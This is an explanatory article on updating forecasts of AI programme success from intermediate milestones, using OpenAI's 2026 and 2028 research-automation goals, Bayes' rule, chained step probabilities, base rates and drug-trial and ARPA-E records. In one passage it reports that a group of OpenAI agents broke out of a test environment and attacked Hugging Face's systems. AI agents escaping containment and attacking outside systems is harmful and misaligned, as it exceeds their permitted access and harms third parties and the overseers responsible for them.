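# Forecasting whether a large AI development effort will succeed from its intermediate milestones

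## What a staged AI programme is, and how a milestone changes a probability

Companies that develop artificial intelligence sometimes announce a distant goal and a step towards it, with a date for each. Such an effort is a programme, meaning organised research or engineering with a stated final goal, a budget and usually a deadline. The step is a milestone, an intermediate technical result that the programme states in advance and then reaches or misses. Forecasters want to know how much reaching or missing a milestone should change the probability that the whole programme succeeds. The arithmetic is old and short, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

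### OpenAI's two dates

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave two target dates for its programme to automate its own research. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026, meaning systems that use a lot of computing power and noticeably speed up the human researchers. By March 2028 it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects on its own. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

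In an interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguished an AI intern from an AI researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its task has to be. Someone might give an intern one particular idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. A full researcher could act on an instruction as loose as "go solve alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Pachocki did not expect systems of that kind within the year. The Fortune journalist Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, similarly described the 2028 goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

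On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Its post, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements, and whether outsiders should accept it is a separate question. The company also reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, with eighteen months to go.

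A large gap remained between the two. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. (An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) When agents successfully finished tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had needed to step in at least once in more than half of the cases. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still described its agents' performance as uneven.

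### What a forecast needs

Pachocki's two dates are specific, but what the company must have built by then is much less so. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction" the day after the livestream. Altman called both goals "plausible", which could mean 20% or 80%. Someone has to supply a success criterion, a date and a list of milestones before anyone can put a probability on the programme.

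The success criterion is the written test that decides whether the programme met its final goal by its date. OpenAI has described its 2028 goal in several ways, some harder to meet than others. In October 2025 the goal was a system that delivers larger projects autonomously. By the following June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) were saying in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research in tandem with its staff by March 2028. If agents were running 60% of OpenAI's experiments that month, but employees still chose every project and stepped in most days, the company would easily meet the June description but fall short of the October one. A forecaster could consistently give 70% to the June description and 25% to the October one. Two people who don't first settle on a criterion may argue about the forecast even though they expect the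 same outcome.

Altman similarly said in the livestream that he thought it more useful to name the goal of an automated researcher, and define what that means, than to look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfies everyone. Until the company publishes a test, forecasters have to write their own. For example, a test could require the system to take a one-paragraph aim, then plan and finish a project that would take a staff team three months, with no human intervention and a result that a panel of outside researchers judges publishable. Forecasters can choose a different project length or panel, as long as they do so before the result is known.

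Setting a target date also means deciding how to count deliberate delays. A programme can miss its date because the technology did not work or because its managers chose to slow down. The second is a real possibility for OpenAI. After a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares safety standards. Under a strict reading, a deliberate pause that runs past March 2028 counts as failure, even if everyone involved considers it wise. A forecaster estimating only technical feasibility should say so, and should expect a higher probability.

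The list of milestones has to exist before the results come in. Companies have an incentive to publicise the steps they reach and keep quiet about the rest, so a list assembled afterwards will consist mostly of successes. OpenAI named one dated technical step, the intern, on the way to its automated researcher. Altman also thought it plausible that models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028, but nobody could score that without first deciding how small a discovery can be and still count.

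### Whose success, and by when

Even with a criterion in hand, it is easy to slide between three different events. One is that this programme succeeds: OpenAI itself meets the criterion by March 2028. Another is that the goal is reached by that date, whether by OpenAI, by a rival or by a company nobody has heard of yet. And then there is the event that somebody gets there eventually. Each event contains the one before it, so the probabilities can only stay level or rise:

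P(OpenAI by March 2028) ≤ P(anyone by March 2028) ≤ P(anyone, ever)

The gaps can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 25% chance of success, and thinks that if OpenAI fails, there is still a 40% chance that another developer meets the criterion in time. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are only illustrative.) The chance that anyone does it by March 2028 is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55. So the forecaster can consistently say that OpenAI will probably fail and that the world will probably have an automated AI researcher by then.

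News also changes the three probabilities by different amounts. If a third of OpenAI's researchers left for a competitor after a quarrel, the company's own chances would drop, but the chance that anyone succeeds might hardly change. A slowdown across the whole industry would lower both dated probabilities and might leave the undated one unchanged. Palazzolo called automated research a holy grail for companies like OpenAI. Because several companies are pursuing it, the success of one programme is a poor proxy for the success of the field.

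### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25% is odds of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

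posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the programme will succeed, divided by how probable it is if the programme will fail. Written out for a reached milestone, with P(A|B) standing for the probability of A on the assumption that B has happened, the rule becomes:

P(success|reached) / P(failure|reached) = P(success) / P(failure) × P(reached|success) / P(reached|failure)

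This follows from P(success|reached) = P(success) × P(reached|success) / P(reached), which also holds with "failure" in place of "success". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(reached).

Now take a programme with a 25% prior probability of success. The forecaster thinks that if the programme is going to succeed, it has a 0.9 chance of reaching its milestone on time. The chance is below 1 because a programme can miss an early milestone and still recover. If the programme is going to fail, the forecaster puts the chance at 0.45, because a programme can reach the milestone and fail later. For example, the company might develop agents that carry out well-specified experiments, but never ones that can tell which experiments are worth running.

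The likelihood ratio for reaching the milestone is 0.9 / 0.45 = 2. Prior odds of 1 to 3 therefore become 2 to 3, which is a probability of 2/5, or 40%. The likelihood ratio for missing it is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. In that case the same prior odds become 2 to 33, which is a probability of 2/35, or about 5.7%.

Some people find this easier to follow with whole programmes than with odds. Imagine 400 of them, all exactly like this one:

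| | Reach the milestone | Miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to succeed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Go on to fail | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 225 | 175 | 400 |

Of the 225 programmes that reach the milestone, 90 (40%) succeed, compared with 10 (5.7%) of the 175 that miss it. Most programmes that reach the milestone still fail, even though reaching it is good evidence of success, because three times as many programmes fail as succeed overall.

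People tend to neglect the 0.45, the probability that a failing programme reaches the milestone. A successful programme would nearly always have reached it, but that settles only the top half of the likelihood ratio. If the prior stays at 25% and the 0.9 is unchanged, but failing programmes reach the milestone with probability 0.85, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and the posterior is 26%, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing. If failing programmes reach it only one time in ten, the ratio is 9 and the posterior is 75%. Two people who accept the same announcement and start from the same prior can therefore differ by 49 points solely because they disagree about how likely a failing programme is to reach the milestone.

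The chance that *anyone* meets the criterion by the date, previously 55%, needs a separate calculation. If OpenAI's chance rises to 40% and the chance of a rival succeeding where OpenAI fails stays at 40%, the total becomes 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64, a gain of 9 points compared with OpenAI's 15. But the rivals' figure might well change too. If OpenAI reached its milestone with methods that every large developer uses, the result is also evidence in the rivals' favour. If their chance rises from 40% to 50%, the total becomes 70%.

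### Why nobody should expect to become more optimistic

The two posteriors in the example, 40% and 5.7%, have to fit together with the prior. Before the deadline, the forecaster's chance that the programme reaches its milestone is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5625, or 56.25%. The chance of a miss is the remaining 43.75%. Weight each posterior by the chance of ending up there:

0.5625 × 40% + 0.4375 × 5.7% = 22.5% + 2.5% = 25%

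This is exactly the prior. The table sorts the original 100 successes into two columns, 90 in one and 10 in the other, which doesn't change their total. Whatever the numbers, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior.

It follows that a forecaster who expects to raise their probability should already have raised it. Suppose someone says 25% today but expects, averaging over what might happen in September, to say 30% in October. Their beliefs already imply 30%, so the 25% is a mistake. Now suppose they can trade a contract that pays one dollar if the programme succeeds. If they sell it today for 25 cents, the price they now think fair, and buy it back in October at the price they think fair then, they will lose five cents on average, by their own reckoning.

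The rule constrains only the average change, so a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In the example, a rise is more likely than a fall, at 56% against 44%, but it would be smaller, at 15 points against a little over 19. The more confidently people expect a milestone to be reached, the larger the fall from missing it is compared with the rise from reaching it.

OpenAI's intern goal was probably a case of this. Asked about the two dates on CEO Interviews about six months before the deadline, Pachocki pointed to the explosive growth of coding tools and said that OpenAI already used Codex, its coding agent, for most of its actual coding. Later, before the September announcement, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. Both were talking about their own company's product,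 so their claims deserve some discount, but a forecaster following them would have grown more confident well before September that OpenAI would reach the milestone.

Suppose such remarks raise the chance of reaching the milestone from 56% to 95%, and bear on the final goal only through the milestone. The forecast just before the announcement should then be 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 5.7%, or about 38.3%. When the company announces success, the forecast rises by less than two points, because most of the increase from 25% to 40% has already happened over months of interviews and product releases. A forecaster who ignored that earlier evidence and added 15 points on 6 September would reach the right number, but their forecast would have been too low for most of the summer. If they had already updated on the earlier evidence, adding the full 15 points would count it twice.

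Forecasters agree on this arithmetic but disagree about where the 25%, the 0.9 and the 0.45 should come from. Some list every step that still has to go right, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply, so a milestone drops out of the product once it is reached. Others start with the share of comparable past programmes that met their goals, and adjust it for a milestone only as far as the record of those programmes supports. Forecasters who trust measured trends in AI ability update on how much earlier or later the milestone came than the trend predicted. Some people also think that programmes do the easy parts first, so early success is very weak evidence that anyone can do the hardest part.

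## First view: multiply the chances of the steps that remain

Ambitious programmes usually need several things to go right, and success at one rarely makes up for failure at another. A company that wants an automated AI researcher needs agents that can both stay on track for weeks and tell a good research question from a pointless one. Some forecasters therefore multiply the chances of the separate steps.

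The argument for this view starts from the fact that a goal that needs every step can't be more likely than its least likely step. Someone who gives agents only a 30% chance of learning to pick good questions in time can't give the whole programme a higher chance, however well the coding is going. If several steps are doubtful, the chance should be lower still.

Supporters also think listing the steps exposes hidden optimism. Suppose a forecaster gives a ten-step programme a 50% chance because the company is rich and its staff are talented. For that to be right, the steps must average about 93% each, since 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly 0.5. If the forecaster would put hardly any of the steps that high, 50% was too generous.

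### The chain rule

The rule for multiplying is the chain rule of probability. With M1, M2 and so on standing for the steps, and the last step completing the goal, it is:

P(success) = P(M1) × P(M2|M1) × P(M3|M1 and M2) × ...

Each factor is the chance of one step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The rule is exact even if the steps aren't independent. But the forecaster has to imagine the earlier successes properly before estimating the next step, which is hard.

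For example, a forecaster in early 2026 might split OpenAI's 2028 goal into four steps. They give 60% to research interns, 50% to agents that then finish month-long projects without help, 50% to agents that also choose their own questions well, and 80% to making all this reliable enough by March 2028. Multiplying these gives a forecast of 12%. When the interns arrive, their factor becomes 1 and the forecast rises to 20%. Passing a step that had probability p multiplies the forecast by 1/p, so passing a step at 60% raises it by two thirds, while passing one at 95% raises it by only about a twentieth.

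If the programme can't succeed without the milestone, this is Bayes' rule with P(reached|success) fixed at 1. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how often failing programmes reach the milestone. Here that probability is (0.60 − 0.12) / 0.88, or about 0.55. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.83, which raises the probability of success from 12% to 20%, as before.

The 20% still needs adjusting, because the 50% for month-long projects was an average over all the ways the interns might have turned out, from barely working to nearly independent, and the forecaster now knows more about how they did turn out. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help on longer tasks. A forecaster who had expected more independence might cut the 50% to 40%, giving a forecast of 16%, while one who had expected less might raise it to 60%, giving 24%.

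A programme usually needs to complete each step, but not necessarily by the announced date. If the interns had come in December instead of September, OpenAI would have lost three months and might still have succeeded. A missed date should therefore not count as a zero, which would make the whole product zero. It is better to define each step by the latest date that leaves time for the rest, and to lower the chances of the later steps when the programme falls behind. A forecaster should also leave out steps that the programme could bypass. If several routes lead to the goal, a single chain gives too low a figure, and a branching tree of questions, which experts sometimes build, fits better.

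### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The fullest worked example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper uses "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It stresses that this is a high bar, which a superhuman system would fail if it were too expensive, as would a cheap system with large gaps in its abilities. The estimate is the chance that *anyone* meets this bar by 2043, so it covers every company's programme.

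They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events:

| Event | Probability given in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Much closer, but not settled for nearly all tasks |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Achieved for many tasks that a computer can simulate and score |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Achieved for many tasks AI can already do; unknown for the rest |
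| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | Open; mostly pilots and demonstrations |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | Well under way, but not complete |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | No lasting delay so far |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | Short pauses so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | None so far |
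| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

In the discussion under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors explained and defended several of these numbers. For the algorithms, they argued that twenty years is not long, that much easier problems were taking longer, and that AI scientists had often been overconfident about the pace of progress. On learning speed, they contrasted self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. AlphaZero could learn quickly from a huge number of games because a computer can simulate a game perfectly and score it automatically. Driving simulators are imperfect and real collisions are expensive, so car companies have to pay for fleets and human supervisors.

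The running-cost factor is the lowest of the ten. The authors based it on a comparison with the human brain and concluded that hardware and software together had to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. For robots, they pointed out that many people around the world would gladly steer one remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them. They took this as a sign that robot bodies are not good enough for most jobs, even when a human controls them.

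The 70% derailment factor for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. The authors expected that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause such a delay.

One commenter couldn't tell what the 60% for algorithms referred to, and asked whether the other 40% meant that no amount of computing power would be enough. One author replied that the 60% was the chance of algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That clarifies the estimate, but the word "realistic" brings part of the uncertainty about cost into the algorithms factor. A forecaster who then estimates running costs without treating that part as already resolved will count it twice. Each step therefore needs a written criterion, as the final goal does.

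In the same discussion, the authors called their numbers "admittedly imperfect guesses", said that going above 60% for algorithms was completely reasonable, and were open to a higher figure for learning speed. They thought their biggest disagreement with the commenter was over how quickly AI would improve itself. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, their later factors are too low. But they did not accept that 0.4% was an overconfident forecast, because they thought the product was small as a result of their uncertainty about so many of the steps.

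*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also has a passage headed "Is our framework a trick?", and readers who think a factor is settled, or already implied by another, can set it to 100%. Critics still object that the steps are linked and that long chains push forecasts down. The paper's estimate rises to 41% if the deadline is moved to 2100, so the low estimate for 2043 mostly reflects doubt about the date rather than about whether such a system is possible.

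### The estimate in December 2026

About three and a half of the twenty years have passed. None of the ten events is fully settled by the standard of nearly all valuable tasks, though the 60% estimate for algorithms now looks too low, given what agents such as OpenAI's can already do. Reinforcement learning on many tasks at once has become a normal way to train such systems. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which is roughly the limit described in the paper.

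The five derailment factors cover the whole period to 2043, so they remain below 1 even though no derailment has happened so far. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, three and a half years without a derailment raises the product of the five factors from 38% to about 45%. OpenAI's two-week training pause is a small example of an AI-caused delay, but a delay would have to be far longer to matter here.

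The product then depends on how much a forecaster is willing to call settled. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Change to the 2023 estimate | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Credit for three and a half years without derailment | 0.5% |
| Algorithms and fast learning set to 100% | 2% |
| Running costs set to 100% | 12% |
| Derailment risk limited to five more years | 22% |

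The last row cuts the derailment risks, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* advises if AGI looks likely to come sooner. A programme on course to finish in 2031 has only five years in which a war could interrupt it, and if one did, the programme would still have time to recover before 2043. The 22% estimate still uses 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power, and a forecaster who has accepted the other changes would probably raise those too.

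The second row is too strict because it leaves out three years of technical progress, while the later rows are generous because they count success at many tasks as success at nearly all of them. Most of the gap between them comes from running costs. Treating low enough running costs as certain multiplies the forecast by more than six on its own, whereas removing all five derailment risks from the original estimate would multiply it by less than three. On this view, the most important milestone to watch for is cheap AI labour across a wide range of jobs.

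None of these figures applies to OpenAI's 2028 goal, because an automated AI researcher doesn't need robots that can do most physical jobs or enough chips to replace most of the workforce. The goal requires fewer steps, but OpenAI has only about sixteen months to complete them.

### How small errors compound

Multiplying the chances of ten steps gives 11% if each step has an 80% chance of success and 35% if each has a 90% chance. Few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 90% one when judging a technology that doesn't exist yet, but confusing the two in the same direction at all ten steps makes the forecast wrong by a factor of more than three.

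Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the ten factors is randomly too high or too low by an eighth, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Larger errors come from a shared bias, such as when a forecaster is slightly too pessimistic about every step. Adding more steps doesn't correct this, because each new factor carries the same bias.

The 2023 estimate is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to its steps. Suppose someone halves the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80%, 16% becomes 58% and 90% becomes 95%. The product rises about thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%. None of these changes looks unreasonable, except perhaps the one for running costs. This method is much more useful for finding which steps people disagree about than for distinguishing a 0.4% chance from a 4% chance.

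The method can also mislead after good news. If a forecaster has set every factor too low, reaching a milestone corrects only the factor for that milestone, unless they check whether they also underestimated the others. With ten factors of 0.8, passing one step raises the forecast from 11% to 13%. If the forecaster also responds to the success by raising the other nine factors to 0.9, the forecast rises to 39%.

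### When nobody knows how many steps there are

Listing ten events assumes that the forecaster knows what they are. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) leaves the steps unnamed in its forecast, which it uses to model how expectations about AI affect interest rates. It assumes that transformative AI requires n breakthroughs and that each month has a probability p of producing one. Both numbers are unknown, so the paper gives n a probability distribution over a range of whole numbers and p a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

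The waiting time that results has a negative beta-binomial distribution. In its standard form, for a given n, the chance that the last breakthrough comes in month t is:

P(T = t) = C(t−1, n−1) × B(a+n, b+t−n) / B(a, b)

C(t−1, n−1) is the number of ways to place the earlier breakthroughs among the earlier months. B is the beta function, and a and b describe the initial belief about p, under which p averages a / (a+b). Averaging over the possible values of n gives the full forecast. Maresca adds up the monthly probabilities to get yearly ones and assigns any probability beyond sixty years to the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. He fitted the curve to published forecasts, one set from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus.

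A smaller example makes it easier to see how the forecast moves. Suppose a programme needs exactly two breakthroughs within ten years, and the initial belief about p has a = 1 and b = 99, so the average monthly chance is 1%. The programme then has a 30% chance of success. Now suppose five years pass:

- If there has been one breakthrough, the chance of success rises to 47%. Only one more is needed, and the estimate of the monthly chance has also gone up, from 1% to 1.25%.
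- If there has been none, the chance falls to 7%. Both are still needed in half the time, and the estimated monthly chance has dropped to about 0.6%.

The households in Maresca's model don't see the breakthroughs. They update once a year, learning only that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, which he calls passive learning. In the example, they would give a forecast of 18% after five years, whether the programme was halfway to its goal or had achieved nothing. Maresca suggests learning from observed breakthroughs as an extension, and anyone forecasting from milestones needs it, because those observations account for the whole difference between 47% and 7%.

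When n is also unknown, years without success are evidence for a larger n as well as a smaller p. A milestone is then harder to interpret, because it could be one of two required breakthroughs or one of twenty, and in the second case it completes only a small share of the work.

The number of breakthroughs also affects how precisely anyone can predict the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models runaway AI progress whose pace depends on ideas that arrive at random. With the paper's illustrative settings, the runaway point comes after 16.65 months, with little uncertainty, if progress consists of a great many tiny ideas. If progress consists of a few large ideas, the date varies widely, with a 14–20% chance of arrival within the first year and a long tail of late arrivals.

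The breakthrough model behaves similarly. If the monthly chance of a breakthrough is small and known, the typical error in predicting the remaining time, as a share of that time, is about one divided by the square root of the number of breakthroughs left. That is about 25% with sixteen to go and 50% with four to go. So as a programme passes its milestones, the error shrinks in months but grows as a share of the time remaining.

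## Second view: start from how comparable programmes ended

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps means judging a programme from its own plan. Many forecasters think people do this badly even when they know the plan well, so they prefer to start with how similar programmes ended. If 15% of comparable programmes met their goals on time, they start at 15% and then consider how this one differs.

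In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working on a team that was writing a school textbook about decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone how much longer it would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how earlier teams had done from the same point. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years. The expert already knew those figures when he made his own estimate, but he had not thought of them, and his estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's.

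Kahneman calls a forecast based on the plan the inside view and a forecast based on similar cases the outside view. A plan can't list the quarrels, budget cuts and late discoveries that nobody expects, but the record of past programmes includes their effects. Supporters of the outside view start with a figure based on past programmes, then adjust it up or down using what insiders at the AI company know and outsiders don't.

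### Turning a record into a probability

The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable, and the base rate is the share of them that ended in a given way. If ten research programmes passed a stage much like OpenAI's research intern and six of them went on to meet their final goals, the obvious forecast for the next one is 60%. But with very few cases the raw share can be absurd, as when three successes out of three give a forecast of 100%.

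The usual remedy is to treat the underlying success rate as unknown and give it a probability distribution of its own. A forecaster with no idea what the rate is can start with a uniform prior, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. After s successes in n cases, Bayes' rule turns it into a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. Its average is the forecast:

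P(next programme succeeds) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so six successes in ten cases give an estimate of 7/12, or about 58%.

The forecaster should also state how uncertain the underlying rate is. After ten cases, there is a 95% chance that it lies between 31% and 83%. If the record were 60 successes out of 100, the range would narrow to between 50% and 69%. Someone betting on a single programme should still use 58%, but the wide range means that new cases can easily change that figure. One more success would raise it to 62%, and one more failure would lower it to 54%.

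A uniform prior is also generous to ambitious programmes, because it gives them a 50% chance of success before any cases are counted. A forecaster who expects about a quarter of them to succeed could start with parameters 1 and 3 instead. The same ten cases would then give 7/14, or 50%.

To measure the value of the milestone, the forecaster also needs data on programmes that missed it. If only one of ten such programmes eventually succeeded, the uniform prior gives 2/12, or 17%, and the gap between that and the 58% for programmes that passed suggests that the milestone matters a lot. If six of the ten succeeded, passing the milestone made no visible difference. Records of programmes that missed are much harder to find, since few people write histories of missed milestones.

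### When every case so far is a failure

Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson works out what a forecaster could reasonably say despite this. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and who hears each year only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

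Treating each year as a trial and applying the formula above gives silly results. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, researchers in 1956 would have had to expect AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.) Davidson therefore replaces the uniform prior with one that has four adjustable inputs:

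- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, before any failures. For a trial lasting one year, Davidson favours a figure between 1/1000 and 1/100, and uses 1/300 as his central value.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. A higher number means more confidence in the first-trial probability and so a slower reduction. Davidson mostly uses one.
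- The start date decides which failures count. He mainly uses 1956, and also tries 2000.
- The trial definition decides what counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes, and n trials have failed, then:

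P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the annual chance of success after seventy failed years is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. With ten virtual successes it would be 1/307. The failures reduce the annual chance by less than a fifth in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be very surprised that it hasn't arrived, so they should change their estimate only slightly.

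For one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (N + n + m − 1). Over the eleven years from 2026 to 2036, that is 11/380, or 2.9%. Davidson calculated 4% from the same assumptions, starting at the end of 2020. Counting researcher-years instead raised it to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. A tenfold increase in computing power, which can happen within a few years, contains about 231 increases of 1%. His overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

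The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to justify. Davidson bases it on reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. Epoch AI counts only about ten examples in the first class. The method therefore still has the problem of choosing comparable cases, but it makes clear how much depends on that choice.

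Critics object that research is not a series of independent, identical trials. They argue that the chance of building AGI was surely lower in 1957 than in 2026, because each year's work builds on what earlier researchers learned. Davidson accepts that the assumption is not literally true, but replies that one can instead treat the result as a probability distribution over the total time, labour or computing power AGI will require. He thinks this family of distributions is flexible enough, and that another family with similar inputs would give similar answers. He also tried versions in which researchers have to reach several goals, at once or in sequence. These lowered the chance of AGI in the early decades but gave similar results for 2036, because they made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached.

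This is a good reply for someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived, but it does not help someone who also knows which milestones have been reached. In the two-breakthrough example from the previous section, five years without final success left the chance at 47% if the programme had made one breakthrough and 7% if it had made none. Davidson deliberately leaves out that kind of evidence and offers his figure as a prior for others to update.

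In 2022, Epoch AI listed as a weakness that the method's near-term forecasts were too high, because it ignored how far AI systems of the time were from AGI. By December 2026, the same omission makes the forecasts too low. To go from 2.9% to 50% for AGI by 2036, a forecaster would need the evidence that Davidson leaves out to be about 34 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. That likelihood ratio would be very large for any single milestone, but it is much less surprising for everything that has happened in AI since 2020 taken together, including agents that carry out research tasks of several days.

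### Programmes with a record at every stage

In some fields, thousands of programmes have gone through the same stages, so a forecaster can measure how much passing each stage raised the chance of success. Drug development is the best example. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials test whether it works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 trials test it in larger groups and against other treatments. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 database entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Its algorithm traced each pairing of a drug and a disease from phase to phase, and filled in phases that must have taken place but were missing from the database.

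Of the drug industry's programmes that entered Phase 1, 66.4% reached Phase 2 and 13.8% ended in approval. Since an approved drug has normally passed every phase, a drug that reached Phase 2 had a roughly 21% chance of approval (13.8 / 66.4). For drugs that reached Phase 3, the chance was 59%.

| Stage reached | Chance of approval | Likelihood ratio for getting there from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
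| Phase 1 | 13.8% | |
| Phase 2 | about 21% | 1.6 |
| Phase 3 | 59% | 5.5 |

(As Wong, Siah and Lo reported in *Corrigendum* (2018), a spreadsheet problem had put wrong numbers into some columns of their tables. The figures here come from columns that the correction did not list.)

Passing Phase 2 is much stronger evidence that a drug will succeed than passing Phase 1. Most drugs are safe enough to continue past Phase 1, including most of those that don't work. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether the drug treats the disease, and a large share of the drugs that fail do so there. A forecaster who gave the two results equal weight would overestimate a drug's chances after Phase 1 and underestimate them after Phase 2.

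Energy research has a record of a different kind. ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy technology, requires its project teams to report every quarter. A programme director then rates each project green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed important ones and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) includes the chance of moving from one rating to another by the next quarter:

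| Rating now | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The current rating is a good guide to the next quarter's, since a green project is about sixteen times as likely as a red one to be green next time. Applying the table four times gives the chances a year ahead, assuming that only the current rating matters. The chance of being green in a year is then 53% for a project that is green today, 40% for a yellow one and 28% for a red one. The assumption probably understates how well today's rating predicts next year's, because a strong team tends to stay strong in ways that a single rating doesn't capture. Still, a year is a long time in these projects, which usually last two or three, and OpenAI's automated researcher was eighteen months away when the company announced its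 intern.

The agency terminated only 25 of 440 projects early, and 22 of those were red in their last quarter. About 39% of all projects had at least one red quarter, so at most about 15% of the projects that went red ended early. Elsewhere the chapter counts 234 completed projects instead of 440, which would raise that maximum to 27%. Either way, most projects that missed important milestones kept going to the end of their funding, though that does not mean their technology worked.

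Part of the explanation is that programme directors change the milestones. When a team misses one because it was too ambitious, the director may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the agency's database does not capture changes to a target or a date. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), an analysis of the agency's data, found that staff changed projects' budgets and timelines more readily in response to poor performance than to strong performance. This may well be good management, but it makes a green rating weaker evidence, because some projects are green only against an easier target than their original one. A forecaster should score a programme against the milestones it first announced.

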